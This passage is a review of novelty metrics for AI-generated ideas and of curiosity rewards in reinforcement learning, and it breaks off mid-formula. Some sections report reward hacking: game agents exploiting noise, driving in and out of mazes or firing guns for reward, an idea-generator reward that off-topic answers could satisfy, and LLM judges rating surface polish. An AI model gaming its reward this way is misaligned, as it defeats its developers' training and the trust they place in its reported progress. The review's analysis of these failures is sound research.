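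Many novelty scores assume that new ideas lie in sparse regions of the embedding space, as the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) explains. But fields differ in how closely their papers are packed. A distance that is unusual in one field may be ordinary in another, so raw distances can't be compared across fields.

Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, compare an idea's isolation with that of its neighbours. Their measure, Relative Neighbor Density, works in four steps:

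1. Calculate the idea's average cosine distance to its 50 nearest papers.
2. Find its 100 nearest papers.
3. Calculate the same average for each of those papers.
4. Report the percentage of them whose average is no larger than the idea's.

For example, using five neighbours instead of 100, suppose an idea in a crowded field has an average distance of 0.20 and its neighbours have 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.22. The idea is at least as isolated as four of the five, so it scores 80. Another idea, in a sparse field, has an average distance of 0.30 and its neighbours have 0.25, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.40. It is at least as isolated as only one of the five, so it scores 20, even though raw distance would rank it as the more novel idea.

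Wang and colleagues tested the measure against a database of about 28 million papers. They used recent papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the journal *Nature Medicine* as novel examples, and the most cited older papers from the same places as non-novel ones. The results below are AUROC values, the chance that a random novel example scores above a random non-novel one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

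| Measure | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Mixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to the 100 nearest papers | 0.851 | 0.757 | 0.395 |
| Average distance to the 5 nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 10 related papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

The correction made little difference within a field but a large difference across fields. But the figure of 0.362 probably exaggerates the problem. Even if every computer-science paper outscored every medical one, pooling the two test sets would give the five-paper measure about 0.67. The mixed set must therefore have consisted mostly of unfavourable comparisons, such as new medical papers against old computer-science ones.

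The test also favours measures of density. Highly cited papers attract follow-up work, which fills the space around them, and Wang and colleagues define an idea as less novel the more existing work resembles it. All the novel examples date from 2024 or later and all the others from 2023 or earlier, so a score that only detected a paper's age would also do well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their non-novel examples may be too easy to tell apart and that recently rejected papers would make a harder test.

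Liu and Zhai tested Relative Neighbor Density and other embedding measures on submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR that reviewers had given the highest or lowest novelty ratings. The measures got AUROC values between 0.42 and 0.62. This doesn't settle whether they can detect novelty, because the reviewers' novelty ratings matched the accept-or-reject decision for at least 93% of the papers and so may mostly reflect overall quality.

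One drawback of percentiles is that they can't show whether one field is more inventive than another. Wang and colleagues show that their scores have the same distribution in every field. Scores also can't exceed 100. When Liu and Zhai compared papers with pools from a related task and from an unrelated one, the measure often gave 100 for both. An irrelevant text could also score 100, since it would be far from everything while its nearest papers would have close neighbours of their own.

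### Why newer studies don't rely on distance alone

Two papers from November 2026 use embedding distance as one measure among several. D'Ambrosio and colleagues studied models that had never seen a topic or had partly forgotten it. They didn't rely on embedding distance alone because embeddings can confuse content with style and a single vector can't represent every fine distinction. They also had a language model rate each idea's novelty, utility and feasibility, and compared which words the different models favoured.

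Their results include both kinds of disagreement. On backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, a model made to forget the topic produced ideas that differed significantly from an ordinary model's in embedding space (p < 0.001), but the judge rated them no better on any of the three criteria. On three other topics, after a stronger model had refined the ideas, the judge still rated the forgetful models' ideas as more novel, while the embedding differences were significant in only some cases. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that embeddings may miss nuances within a topic. They did not measure how far refinement had moved each idea, because a different model had written the refined version, and a change of model usually dominates the embedding distance. No people rated the ideas, so some of the disagreement could be due to errors by the judge.

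Chen and colleagues studied creative writing and problem-solving instead of research ideas. They warn that embedding scores may miss subtler differences between answers, so they added a language-model judge and a minimum quality standard. They also found that embedding distance between instructions is a poor guide to how differently a model will behave. From the same 640 candidate instructions, they chose ten by embedding distance and ten by how much the model's answers changed. With a small Qwen model, 39% of answers were both good and novel under the first method and 52% under the second. The second method also screened for quality, but measuring changes in the answers still worked better in a separate test that varied only the distance measure.

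### Language models as novelty judges

Using a language model to judge novelty instead of measuring distance brings other problems. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models on pairs of research ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated ICLR paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. In one version of the test, the other came from an older language model that had simply been asked for a novel idea. The prompt included a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Deleting that sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy to below 50%. Even if the test mislabeled which idea was novel, these changes show that the model's judgments are unreliable, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

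Showing the judges related papers helped some of them but hurt others. One judge had rated a combination of two concepts as new, as reviewers had. After it was given a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a "direct combination of existing ingredients". *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) also found that models' explanations closely resembled experts' on 1,381 research ideas, but their scores often differed from the experts' scores.

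A judge can even agree with reviewers without checking novelty. Liu and Zhai examined RAG-Novelty, a system in which a language model rates a paper after retrieving similar ones. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When they gave the system material retrieved for a random other paper instead, the correlation was still 0.68. The system also lowered its score for only 28% of papers when the pool it searched contained an exact copy, so it was apparently rating how good the papers looked.

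GPT-5 was much steadier in Bhushan and colleagues' study, where removing parts of the prompt lowered its correlation with the annotators from 0.73 to 0.68 at worst. Its task was narrower than that of the judges in Sternlicht and colleagues' study, who had to decide what was new in a whole research field, mostly from memory. GPT-5 compared each attempt with at most nine earlier ones and usually had access to all of them.

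### Novelty as a training reward

Some developers already train idea generators on embedding-distance scores. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for correct format and one for novelty. The program retrieves related papers, averages their cosine similarity to the new idea, and converts the result into an innovation score from 0 to 10. Any score above 5 earns the novelty reward, so the model gains nothing by moving further from the related papers after passing that threshold. But neither part of the reward checks whether the idea makes sense, so a correctly formatted answer on an unrelated subject could earn the full reward.

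A reward based on a language-model judge can also be gamed. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports "numerous forms of reward hacking" during the training of an idea generator. The researchers responded by revising the judge's instructions and having several models deliberate.

*TIGER* (November 2026) trains a model to suit a particular researcher's taste, but rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring it so that persuasive phrasing doesn't raise the score. A separate judge subtracts points for ideas that repackage existing work, invent gaps in the literature or would be of little value even if they succeeded. Neutral rewriting might still leave in a term like "resonance graph", because it looks like part of the method. The judge would then have to recognise the copied method from its own knowledge or from the literature review supplied with the request.

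## Novelty search in robot mazes

The best evidence that a reward for novelty can work by itself comes from simulated robots. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, first described a method called novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). It ignores the goal of a task and rewards a robot only for doing something that earlier robots haven't done. Their longer study, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), found that novelty search could solve a maze in which rewarding progress toward the goal almost always failed. The method describes each robot's behaviour with a short list of numbers and measures distances between the lists, so it needs no text embeddings.

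### Dead ends near the goal

Novelty search is a form of evolutionary search, a method modeled on natural selection. A program scores each candidate solution in a population, copies the highest scorers with random changes, then scores the copies and repeats the process. The score, called fitness, normally measures progress toward a goal.

In the maze experiments, each candidate was a small neural network that steered a robot. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and a rough compass that pointed to the goal. An evolutionary program called NEAT started with simple networks and gradually added neurons and connections. Fitness was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when time ran out.

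Scoring robots by their distance from the goal fails when a maze has a dead end close to the goal. Suppose the dead end stops 10 units short of the goal, while the real route first leads 80 units away from it. A robot stuck in the dead end scores higher than one that has covered half the real route, so the program breeds the stuck robot and discards the other. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following the fitness score leads the search away from the solution. They argue that deception gets more likely as goals become more ambitious, because designers can't tell in advance which intermediate steps to reward.

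### Scoring a robot by where it ends up

Novelty search keeps the evolutionary program but changes the score:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record the x and y coordinates of its final position.
2. Find the k nearest endpoints among the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
3. Average the distances to those k endpoints. This average is the robot's novelty.
4. Add the endpoint to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
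5. Breed the robots with the highest novelty, and repeat until one ends within five units of the goal.

The average in step 3 measures how empty the surrounding space is, so Lehman and Stanley call it sparseness:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest endpoint to x. With k = 1, the score is the nearest-item distance from the first section. In the maze, dist is the squared straight-line distance. Suppose k = 2 and a robot ends at (10, 10), where its nearest neighbours are (12, 10) and (10, 13). The squared distances are 4 and 9, so it scores 6.5. Another robot ends at (60, 40), with neighbours at (50, 40) and (60, 60), and scores (100 + 400)/2 = 250. The program breeds the second robot even if it ended further from the goal. Once several of its descendants have ended nearby, new robots that end in that area no longer get a high score.

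The two coordinates are the robot's behaviour descriptor, the short list of features the program uses to determine whether two candidates behave differently. The descriptor doesn't include the robot's route.

The archive keeps the search from drifting back to places earlier generations explored. According to *BR-NS* (2021), earlier experiments suggest that scoring against an archive gives more reliable results and more even coverage than scoring against the current population alone. But the archive may not need to keep old entries for long. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the latest 250 entries, novelty search still solved their hard maze in all 40 runs.

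The program does not use the goal to choose which robots breed, but it checks every robot against the goal and stops when one reaches it. Novelty search therefore depends on someone being able to recognise a solution.

### The results

Lehman and Stanley ran the same program with three scores: novelty, fitness, and a random number. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random number |
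|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, where one evaluation is a test of one robot, while fitness-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, fitness-based search succeeded three times (a later passage in the paper says four). This was no better than search guided by random numbers, so deception had made the fitness score useless as a guide.

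The method also worked on a harder problem, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second of a 15-second test. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for a search that rewarded distance. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 with the distance-based search. Lehman and Stanley attribute the difference to the limited number of ways to fall over. After the search has found several of them, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

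Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is generally better than goal-seeking search. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (July 2026) still treats pure novelty search and novelty-augmented optimisation as two separate problems.

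### Removing the walls

In the enclosed maze, a robot that couldn't steer hit a wall and ended up in one of a few places where many others had already stopped. To reach a new place, a robot had to steer around the walls. The novelty score therefore rewarded steering, although it had no explicit term for it. Because the outer walls limited where robots could go, a search that kept finding new places was likely to find the goal.

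Lehman and Stanley tested this explanation by removing two walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could leave and wander across the empty space outside. The inner obstacles, the descriptor and the program stayed the same, but novelty search succeeded in only 5% of runs, down from 97.5%, and fitness-based search succeeded in 2%. That is five successes for novelty search and two for fitness-based search in 200 runs overall. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven a little under half the time, so these results are not good evidence that novelty search was still better in the open maze.

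A robot can easily game the novelty score in an open maze by leaving the maze. Outside, any slight change of direction leads to a new endpoint, so the robot can earn a high score without learning anything about the maze.

Removing the walls made the space much larger and new parts of it much easier to reach, and the experiment doesn't show which change did more damage. Other results are consistent with either explanation. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains and proposes combining it with human guidance. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can do poorly in vast behaviour spaces, citing work by Cuccu and Gomez among others. Cuccu and Gomez found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage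 over selecting for fitness on a task with a much larger space of solutions than earlier studies had used.

### What counts as different behaviour

Designers also had to choose a robot's endpoint as the behaviour that mattered. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) notes that designers build the behaviour space by hand, using what they know about the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) presents this as a basic weakness, because the variety that novelty search achieves depends on the designer's beliefs.

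In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) measured how much a bad choice harms performance. They used a grid of 100 by 100 squares instead of a maze. Each candidate was a set of four points that started in one corner, and each random change could move a point by up to three squares in each direction. The search had to bring the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three points were irrelevant to the task.

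With only the first point in the descriptor, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average to reach the corner. With three points, 21 of 70 runs failed to reach it within two million evaluations, and with all four, 29 failed. The irrelevant points allowed an enormous number of behaviors to count as new without making progress toward the corner.

The one-point result also helps answer the question that the open maze left unanswered. Moving a point on the grid takes no skill, yet almost all of the 70 runs succeeded. Kistemaker and Whiteson counted each failure as two million evaluations, and their average is too low to include more than two failures. So novelty search can succeed even if new behaviour is easy to produce, when the space is small and its coordinates are relevant.

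Kistemaker and Whiteson's general rule is that two candidates should count as having the same behaviour if their descendants have similar prospects. On the grid, two squares that mirror each other across the diagonal from start to target are equally good positions. Treating each such pair as one behaviour cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Pairing squares across the other diagonal made the behaviour space equally small, but it gave the target the same descriptor as the starting corner, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

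Lehman and Stanley had found something similar in the hard maze, where novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs when they described each robot only by its fitness. Two robots at the same distance from the goal then had the same descriptor, even if they were on opposite sides of it, so the search could miss a useful new position. A less precise descriptor of position did much less harm. When they divided the maze into a grid of four by four squares and treated all endpoints in a square as the same, the search took about three times as long as usual but still found the goal, since distant places still had different descriptors.

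Long descriptors don't always hurt performance. Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during a run, which gave 400 numbers instead of two, and performance on the hard maze didn't fall significantly. They credited NEAT, which tries simple networks first and so reaches chaotic behaviour late. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest another reason: a robot's earlier positions largely predict its later ones, so the extra numbers may add little independent variation. They compared descriptors with one and eight positions and found no significant difference on the hard maze, where the positions were highly correlated. On the medium maze, where the correlation was lower, the single position worked better.

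A third, star-shaped maze was an exception to this pattern. The longer descriptor worked much better there, even though the correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze. Many robots got stuck in the star maze's narrow corridors, and Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the route provided useful information that the endpoint didn't. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem. Designers need to know which features matter for success, but not how they matter.

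### Even coverage of a large space

Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that novelty search eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. In the maze, that would mean endpoints scattered evenly over every place a robot can reach. This is useful because nobody can sample endpoints directly. The program can change only the networks, and a random network usually drives into a wall. On Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid, by contrast, a program could have listed all 10,000 squares in less than a sixth of the 63,440 evaluations.

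If the argument is right, it explains much of both the success and the failure. Suppose the target region is a tenth as wide as the whole space along each coordinate. With two coordinates, an even search hits the target about once in 100 tries. With six independent coordinates, it takes about a million tries, and with 300, the length of a GloVe vector, about 10³⁰⁰. Opening the maze also makes a hit less likely. If the maze makes up 1% of the area robots can reach, only one endpoint in 100 falls inside it.

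Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object that a search with an archive should do better than random sampling, at least in some ways. Their objection is partly mistaken, because they take the claim to be about the space of parameters that the program changes rather than the space of behaviours. But *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) offers other evidence that novelty search does more than scatter points. It argues that the search favours candidates whose offspring behave in varied ways, even after it has reached the edges of the behaviour space.

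Bowman and Grindrod's own experiments support the concern about large spaces. They grew an archive by making random changes to existing points and keeping each new point that lay far enough from all the others. They then drew a small ball around each point and measured how much of the region the balls filled:

| Dimensions | Filled by the archive | Best possible packing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 91% |
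| 3 | 21% | 74% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 37% |

New points also passed the distance test more often as the number of dimensions grew. A novelty score can therefore look better in a high-dimensional space while the search covers less of it.

### Minimal criteria

Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal-criteria novelty search in 2010 to address oversized behaviour spaces. A candidate that fails a basic requirement gets a novelty score of zero, and one that passes keeps its full score. In the open maze, for example, a designer could give zero to every robot that ends outside, which would restore the boundary without revealing where the goal is. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that the method can speed up novelty search by using knowledge of the task to shrink the behaviour space.

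Lehman and Stanley compare the idea to natural evolution, in which organisms may live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. The requirement is a kind of quality gate. In the Conditional DAT, the same embeddings determined both novelty and relevance, but a gate can avoid that weakness by checking a fact that the novelty score can't change, such as whether a robot has left the maze.

The method still relies on a well-chosen requirement. If the requirement is so strict that no early candidate passes, every score is zero and the program breeds candidates at random. If it is too loose, candidates can again earn credit for useless differences. Later methods also reward candidates for how well they perform.

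### Replacing the endpoint with an embedding

Novelty search doesn't strictly need a hand-chosen descriptor. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) used one that a model had learned. A simulator produced a video of each robot swarm, the model turned the video into a vector, and the search rewarded only novelty. The program then clustered the results and showed them to a user. The conditions were favourable, though, because the simulator limited what a swarm could do and the aim was to collect varied behaviours, not to reach a particular target.

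A general text embedding offers much less protection. Nobody chose its coordinates for the task, and they vary with features that may be irrelevant, such as text length in Liu and Shu's data and wordiness in Adeola's. A system that raises its novelty score by changing these features is much like the search that moved irrelevant points around a grid. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, but this limit doesn't exclude nonsense the way a wall keeps a robot inside a maze. Reaching a distant part of the space doesn't take skill either, since random nouns outscored language models on the DAT.

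A language model's tendency to write fluent, relevant text somewhat limits how its outputs can vary. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) examined whether embedding distance is meaningful within those limits. A small Qwen model answered one problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination eight times, and another Qwen model embedded its reasoning. Six attempts reached the answer 19 and had very similar vectors. The other two attempts, which answered 31 and 7221, had vectors that were distant from those six and from each other. The paper calls this strong evidence that the embedding captures the logic of the reasoning.

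Eight attempts at one problem can't establish that. The example also shows the risk of rewarding distance alone. Answers in this examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 7221 must be wrong, yet it would get a high novelty score. The paper's method selects for agreement with the majority answer as well as novelty.

*ExTra* (June 2026) trains language models with a novelty reward based on sentence embeddings. Only correct answers earn the reward. This condition, which the paper calls essential, is close to a minimal criterion.

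## Curious agents and the noisy television

Novelty search compares each robot with earlier ones. Engineers can also encourage novelty by having an agent predict what it will observe next and rewarding it for its errors. A model trained on the agent's own experience should predict familiar places well and new ones badly, so a large error suggests new territory. This is an intrinsic reward, meaning the agent computes it for itself, and researchers call an agent trained on it curious. It helps when a task gives almost no feedback, such as a maze whose only reward is at an exit that random movement rarely reaches. But no model can predict the static on a television screen, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for as long as it watches.

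### Paying for prediction errors

Suppose an agent observes xₜ, takes the action aₜ and then observes xₜ₊₁. An encoder φ turns the new observation into a vector, and a neural network f predicts that vector from xₜ and aₜ. The reward is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

r = |f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)|²

The network f keeps training on whatever the agent observes, so a predictable event pays less each time it recurs.

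An agent whose reward equals its prediction error can either walk down a corridor or watch a screen of static. The corridor always looks the same, and the agent's error there halves with each visit, so the rewards are 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. The static gives 0.5 every time. If the agent always picks the larger next reward, it will walk down the corridor once, or twice if it breaks the tie that way, and then watch static forever. Planning ahead doesn't help much, because the corridor's rewards can never total more than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Ten such corridors can't give more than 20, which the static gives in 40 steps.

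The agent can instead be rewarded for the drop in error rather than the error itself. The first visit to the corridor cuts the error from 1 to 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5. The next two visits earn 0.25 and 0.125. Watching the static earns nothing because its error never falls, so the agent keeps exploring as long as it has something left to learn. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) trace both rewards to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991.

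Statisticians call prediction error epistemic, or reducible, if more data would remove it, and aleatoric, or irreducible, if no amount of data would. For a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, for example, the best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. A reward for prediction error counts both kinds, while a reward for the drop in error should count only the reducible kind.

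### Playing games without seeing the score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. They outscored random play in about 75% of the Atari games when their encoder was trained to represent what their actions control, and in 70% when the encoder's weights were random and never trained. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error.

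In Breakout, a player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. The remaining pattern gets more complicated as bricks disappear, so a curious agent earns more reward by hitting bricks. Losing its last life resets the wall to a pattern it already predicts well, so the agent also learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that such results owe a lot to game designers, who lead players from familiar situations to new ones. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

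A high score doesn't prove that an agent explored, either. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from Bank Heist, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves and re-enters the maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained on prediction error learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' positions nor the explosions. Some banks reappeared on top of the car, so the score rose even though the car covered less of the maze.

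### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues didn't notice this problem in their own games, so they built a test for it. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and got a reward only for reaching the room furthest away. It never got there without curiosity, but in most runs with curiosity it learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in some runs the agent eventually reached the goal consistently. The reward at the goal probably made this possible, since it gave an agent that had found the goal a few times a reason to leave the television.

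Agents can also produce noise through their own actions. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes a curious agent in a 3D maze that learned to fire its gun until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture unpredictably. When the researchers removed the fire action, the agent tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, probably because a small turn there changes the whole view. In both cases, it covered less than half as much of the maze as an agent with no curiosity reward.

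### Does noise ever become familiar?

A reward based on embedding distance doesn't use a prediction model, so noise can't earn it by causing prediction errors. If the reference set includes the system's own past outputs and the reward is the distance to the nearest item, an exact repeat earns nothing. But noise doesn't repeat exactly, and in a space with many dimensions, new samples aren't even close to earlier ones, so noise can still earn a reward.

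Suppose each piece of noise gets a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, a common size for text encoders. By the earlier formula for random directions, the cosines between these vectors average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. Among 1,000 earlier vectors, the highest cosine with a new vector is typically about 0.12, or 3.2 standard deviations above average, so the new vector's cosine distance from its nearest neighbour is about 0.88. That distance is 0.94 with ten earlier vectors and still 0.83 with a million.

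Sensible answers to a single prompt lie closer together than noise does because they share a subject. If any two of them have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, a new one can't be at a cosine distance of more than 0.4 from its nearest neighbour. The millionth piece of noise would then earn about twice the highest possible score for a sensible answer. A fixed reference set, such as published papers, makes the measure even easier to game, because the system can repeat one piece of nonsense and earn the full reward each time.

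Real encoders may treat noise differently, since many of them place texts close together. An encoder might even map all gibberish to one small region. After a few samples, new noise would then be close to earlier noise, so its nearest-item distance would fall.

The evidence on this is thin and mixed. *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023) compared random words with a chatbot's reference answers and found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 under the Universal Sentence Encoder but about 0 under another sentence encoder. The random words were therefore about twice as far from the reference answers under the second encoder, but this comparison doesn't measure how far random texts are from each other. *Signal in Noise* (2022) embedded random strings of letters with CharacterBERT, a model that builds a word's vector from its characters. Some strings formed clusters, including one of strings ending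 in "s" and one of mostly short strings, often with repeated letters.

Ordinary text can cluster by surface features too. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average DeBERTa vector, mean similarity was 0.34 among comments cut to ten words and 0.32 among those cut to 150, compared with 0.03 among those cut to forty. Very short and very long comments each occupied their own region, regardless of topic. But random nouns on the DAT stayed far apart even under a sentence encoder. A designer could test a particular encoder by embedding a few thousand random strings and random word lists and checking how quickly the nearest-item distance falls as more are added.

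In at least one experiment with images, a distance-based reward kept favoring noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested EDT, a method that rewards the distance between a new observation and the nearest one in memory. The experiment used pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 was always followed by the same image again, and a 1 by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. EDT continued to give the random digits a higher reward than the repeated zeros.

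### Predicting a random network

An early remedy changed what the agent has to predict. In random network distillation (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*), a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into an embedding. A second network learns to reproduce that embedding, and its squared error is the reward. The target embedding depends only on the current observation, so a coin toss stops producing reward once the second network has learned the embeddings for both outcomes.

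The method did well on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents with no bonus and 4,753 for people. An otherwise similar agent that earned a bonus for failing to predict the next observation scored 400. It moved back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random and the agent couldn't predict which side of the doorway it would end up on.

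Random network distillation also has weaknesses. After collecting the rewards they could reliably get, the agents often kept jumping over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that agents keep earning the bonus for dangerous situations because these are hard to reach and so stay rare in their experience. The bonus also failed to encourage long-term planning. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and agents rarely did this. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) adds that bonuses are uneven across situations at the start of training and become inconsistent later.

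A noise source that never runs out of new images is a more basic problem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and agents using random network distillation got trapped. Each photograph has a fixed embedding, but the network trained to predict that embedding hasn't seen the photograph before, so it predicts poorly and the agent is rewarded for the error. Text-novelty scores share this weakness because they also reward anything unlike what came before.

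### Measuring novelty in steps

Savinov and colleagues defined novelty by how many steps an agent needs to reach an observation from ones it remembers. Their agent keeps a memory of observations from the current episode. A comparator, a network trained on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience, estimates whether the agent could get from a remembered observation to the current one within a few steps. If it could, the agent gets little reward for the current observation. Changing the channel takes one step, so a new picture on the television shouldn't count as novel.

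In a hard version of the maze, agents with this bonus averaged 24.7 points, or 40.5 if the comparator trained alongside them, while agents with a prediction-error bonus averaged 11.2. The team also filled a quarter of the agent's view with random noise in an easier version:

| Bonus | No noise | Constant noise | Noise when the agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
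| Steps, comparator trained beforehand | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Steps, comparator trained alongside | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| New squares on a map of the maze | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

Besides attracting the agents, the noise must have made the maze harder to see or learn. Agents without any bonus lost more than half their points, and those rewarded for new map squares, a bonus that noise can't affect, lost about a third. Under constant noise, agents with the step-based bonus also lost about a third, so the noise probably did little harm to the bonus itself. The step-based bonus worked less well when the agents controlled the noise.

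Another experiment in the paper shows a risk of relying on embeddings alone. When the team replaced the comparator with a dot product of two embeddings and trained only the encoder, agents covered about a tenth as much of the maze as with the full method and a quarter as much as with no bonus. When the team trained the comparator and left the encoder random, agents covered 82% as much as with the full method. But training a separate encoder for each of the two observations raised the dot product's accuracy on the step predictions from 78% to 93%, the same as the comparator's.

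The comparator also needs to be trained on suitable experience. Training it on a single-room level gave worse results in the mazes than using no bonus.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues had their network predict both the next image and how far off that prediction was likely to be. For each pixel, the reward is

squared error − η · predicted variance

where η sets the strength of the correction. The network can reduce its training loss by predicting high variance where its errors stay large, but it incurs a penalty for high variance everywhere else. In the toy example, the predicted variance of the static would rise to 0.5 and, with η = 1, its reward would fall to zero.

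In small grid mazes, a television badly hurt agents trained on plain prediction error but had almost no effect on these agents. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, they outperformed the other methods when a television was present, but random network distillation did better without one. The method depends on good variance estimates. An exploring agent spends much of its time in situations far from its training data, where Mavor-Parker and colleagues admit these estimates may be unreliable.

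### Paying for progress

Rewarding progress avoids the need to estimate the noise directly, but it requires a reliable measure of progress. The simplest measure compares the error on an observation before and after a single training update. Training on a frame of static can also reduce the error on that frame, because the network partly memorises it, even though the next frame will be no easier to predict. The agent can therefore still receive a small reward for watching static.

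Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses a second network to estimate the error that the previous version of the prediction model typically made in similar situations:

r = estimated log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Averaging over similar situations makes the comparison less dependent on a single frame. Because of the logarithm, halving an error always gives the same reward, about 0.69, however small the error already is. In the toy example, the corridor would keep giving a reward of 0.69 until its error stopped halving. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of information gain, a measure of how much the data changed the model's estimated parameters. This is only a lower bound, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that the model learned much.

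In the handwritten-digit test, the rewards for random and repeated digits both fell to zero after about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method needed about 400 and temporarily favoured the random digits. The team also tested agents on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control could freeze the car and replace the agent's observation with random numbers. The figures are the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent reached:

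| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91% | 61% |
| Distance to memory (EDT) | 82% | 54% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 91% | 13% |

The distance reward lost about a third of its coverage but did far better than prediction error. Learning progress lost the least, although three of the other methods in the table covered more without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is too small to be convincing, given five runs per method and a standard deviation of 15 points for learning progress. Some of the losses probably weren't caused by attraction to noise, since even an agent that set the extra control at random would have frozen the car much of the time.

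Results were similar in a 3D maze with 2,176 positions. EDT visited the most positions when there was no noise (1,276), while learning progress visited the most with a noisy wall (1,434) and with an action that triggered random pictures (1,340).

### Estimating the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious goal, rewarding the model's total improvement on everything the agent has visited. Added up over training, each visit contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error that remains on the same observation at the end. They therefore define the reward as

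r = current error − estimated final error

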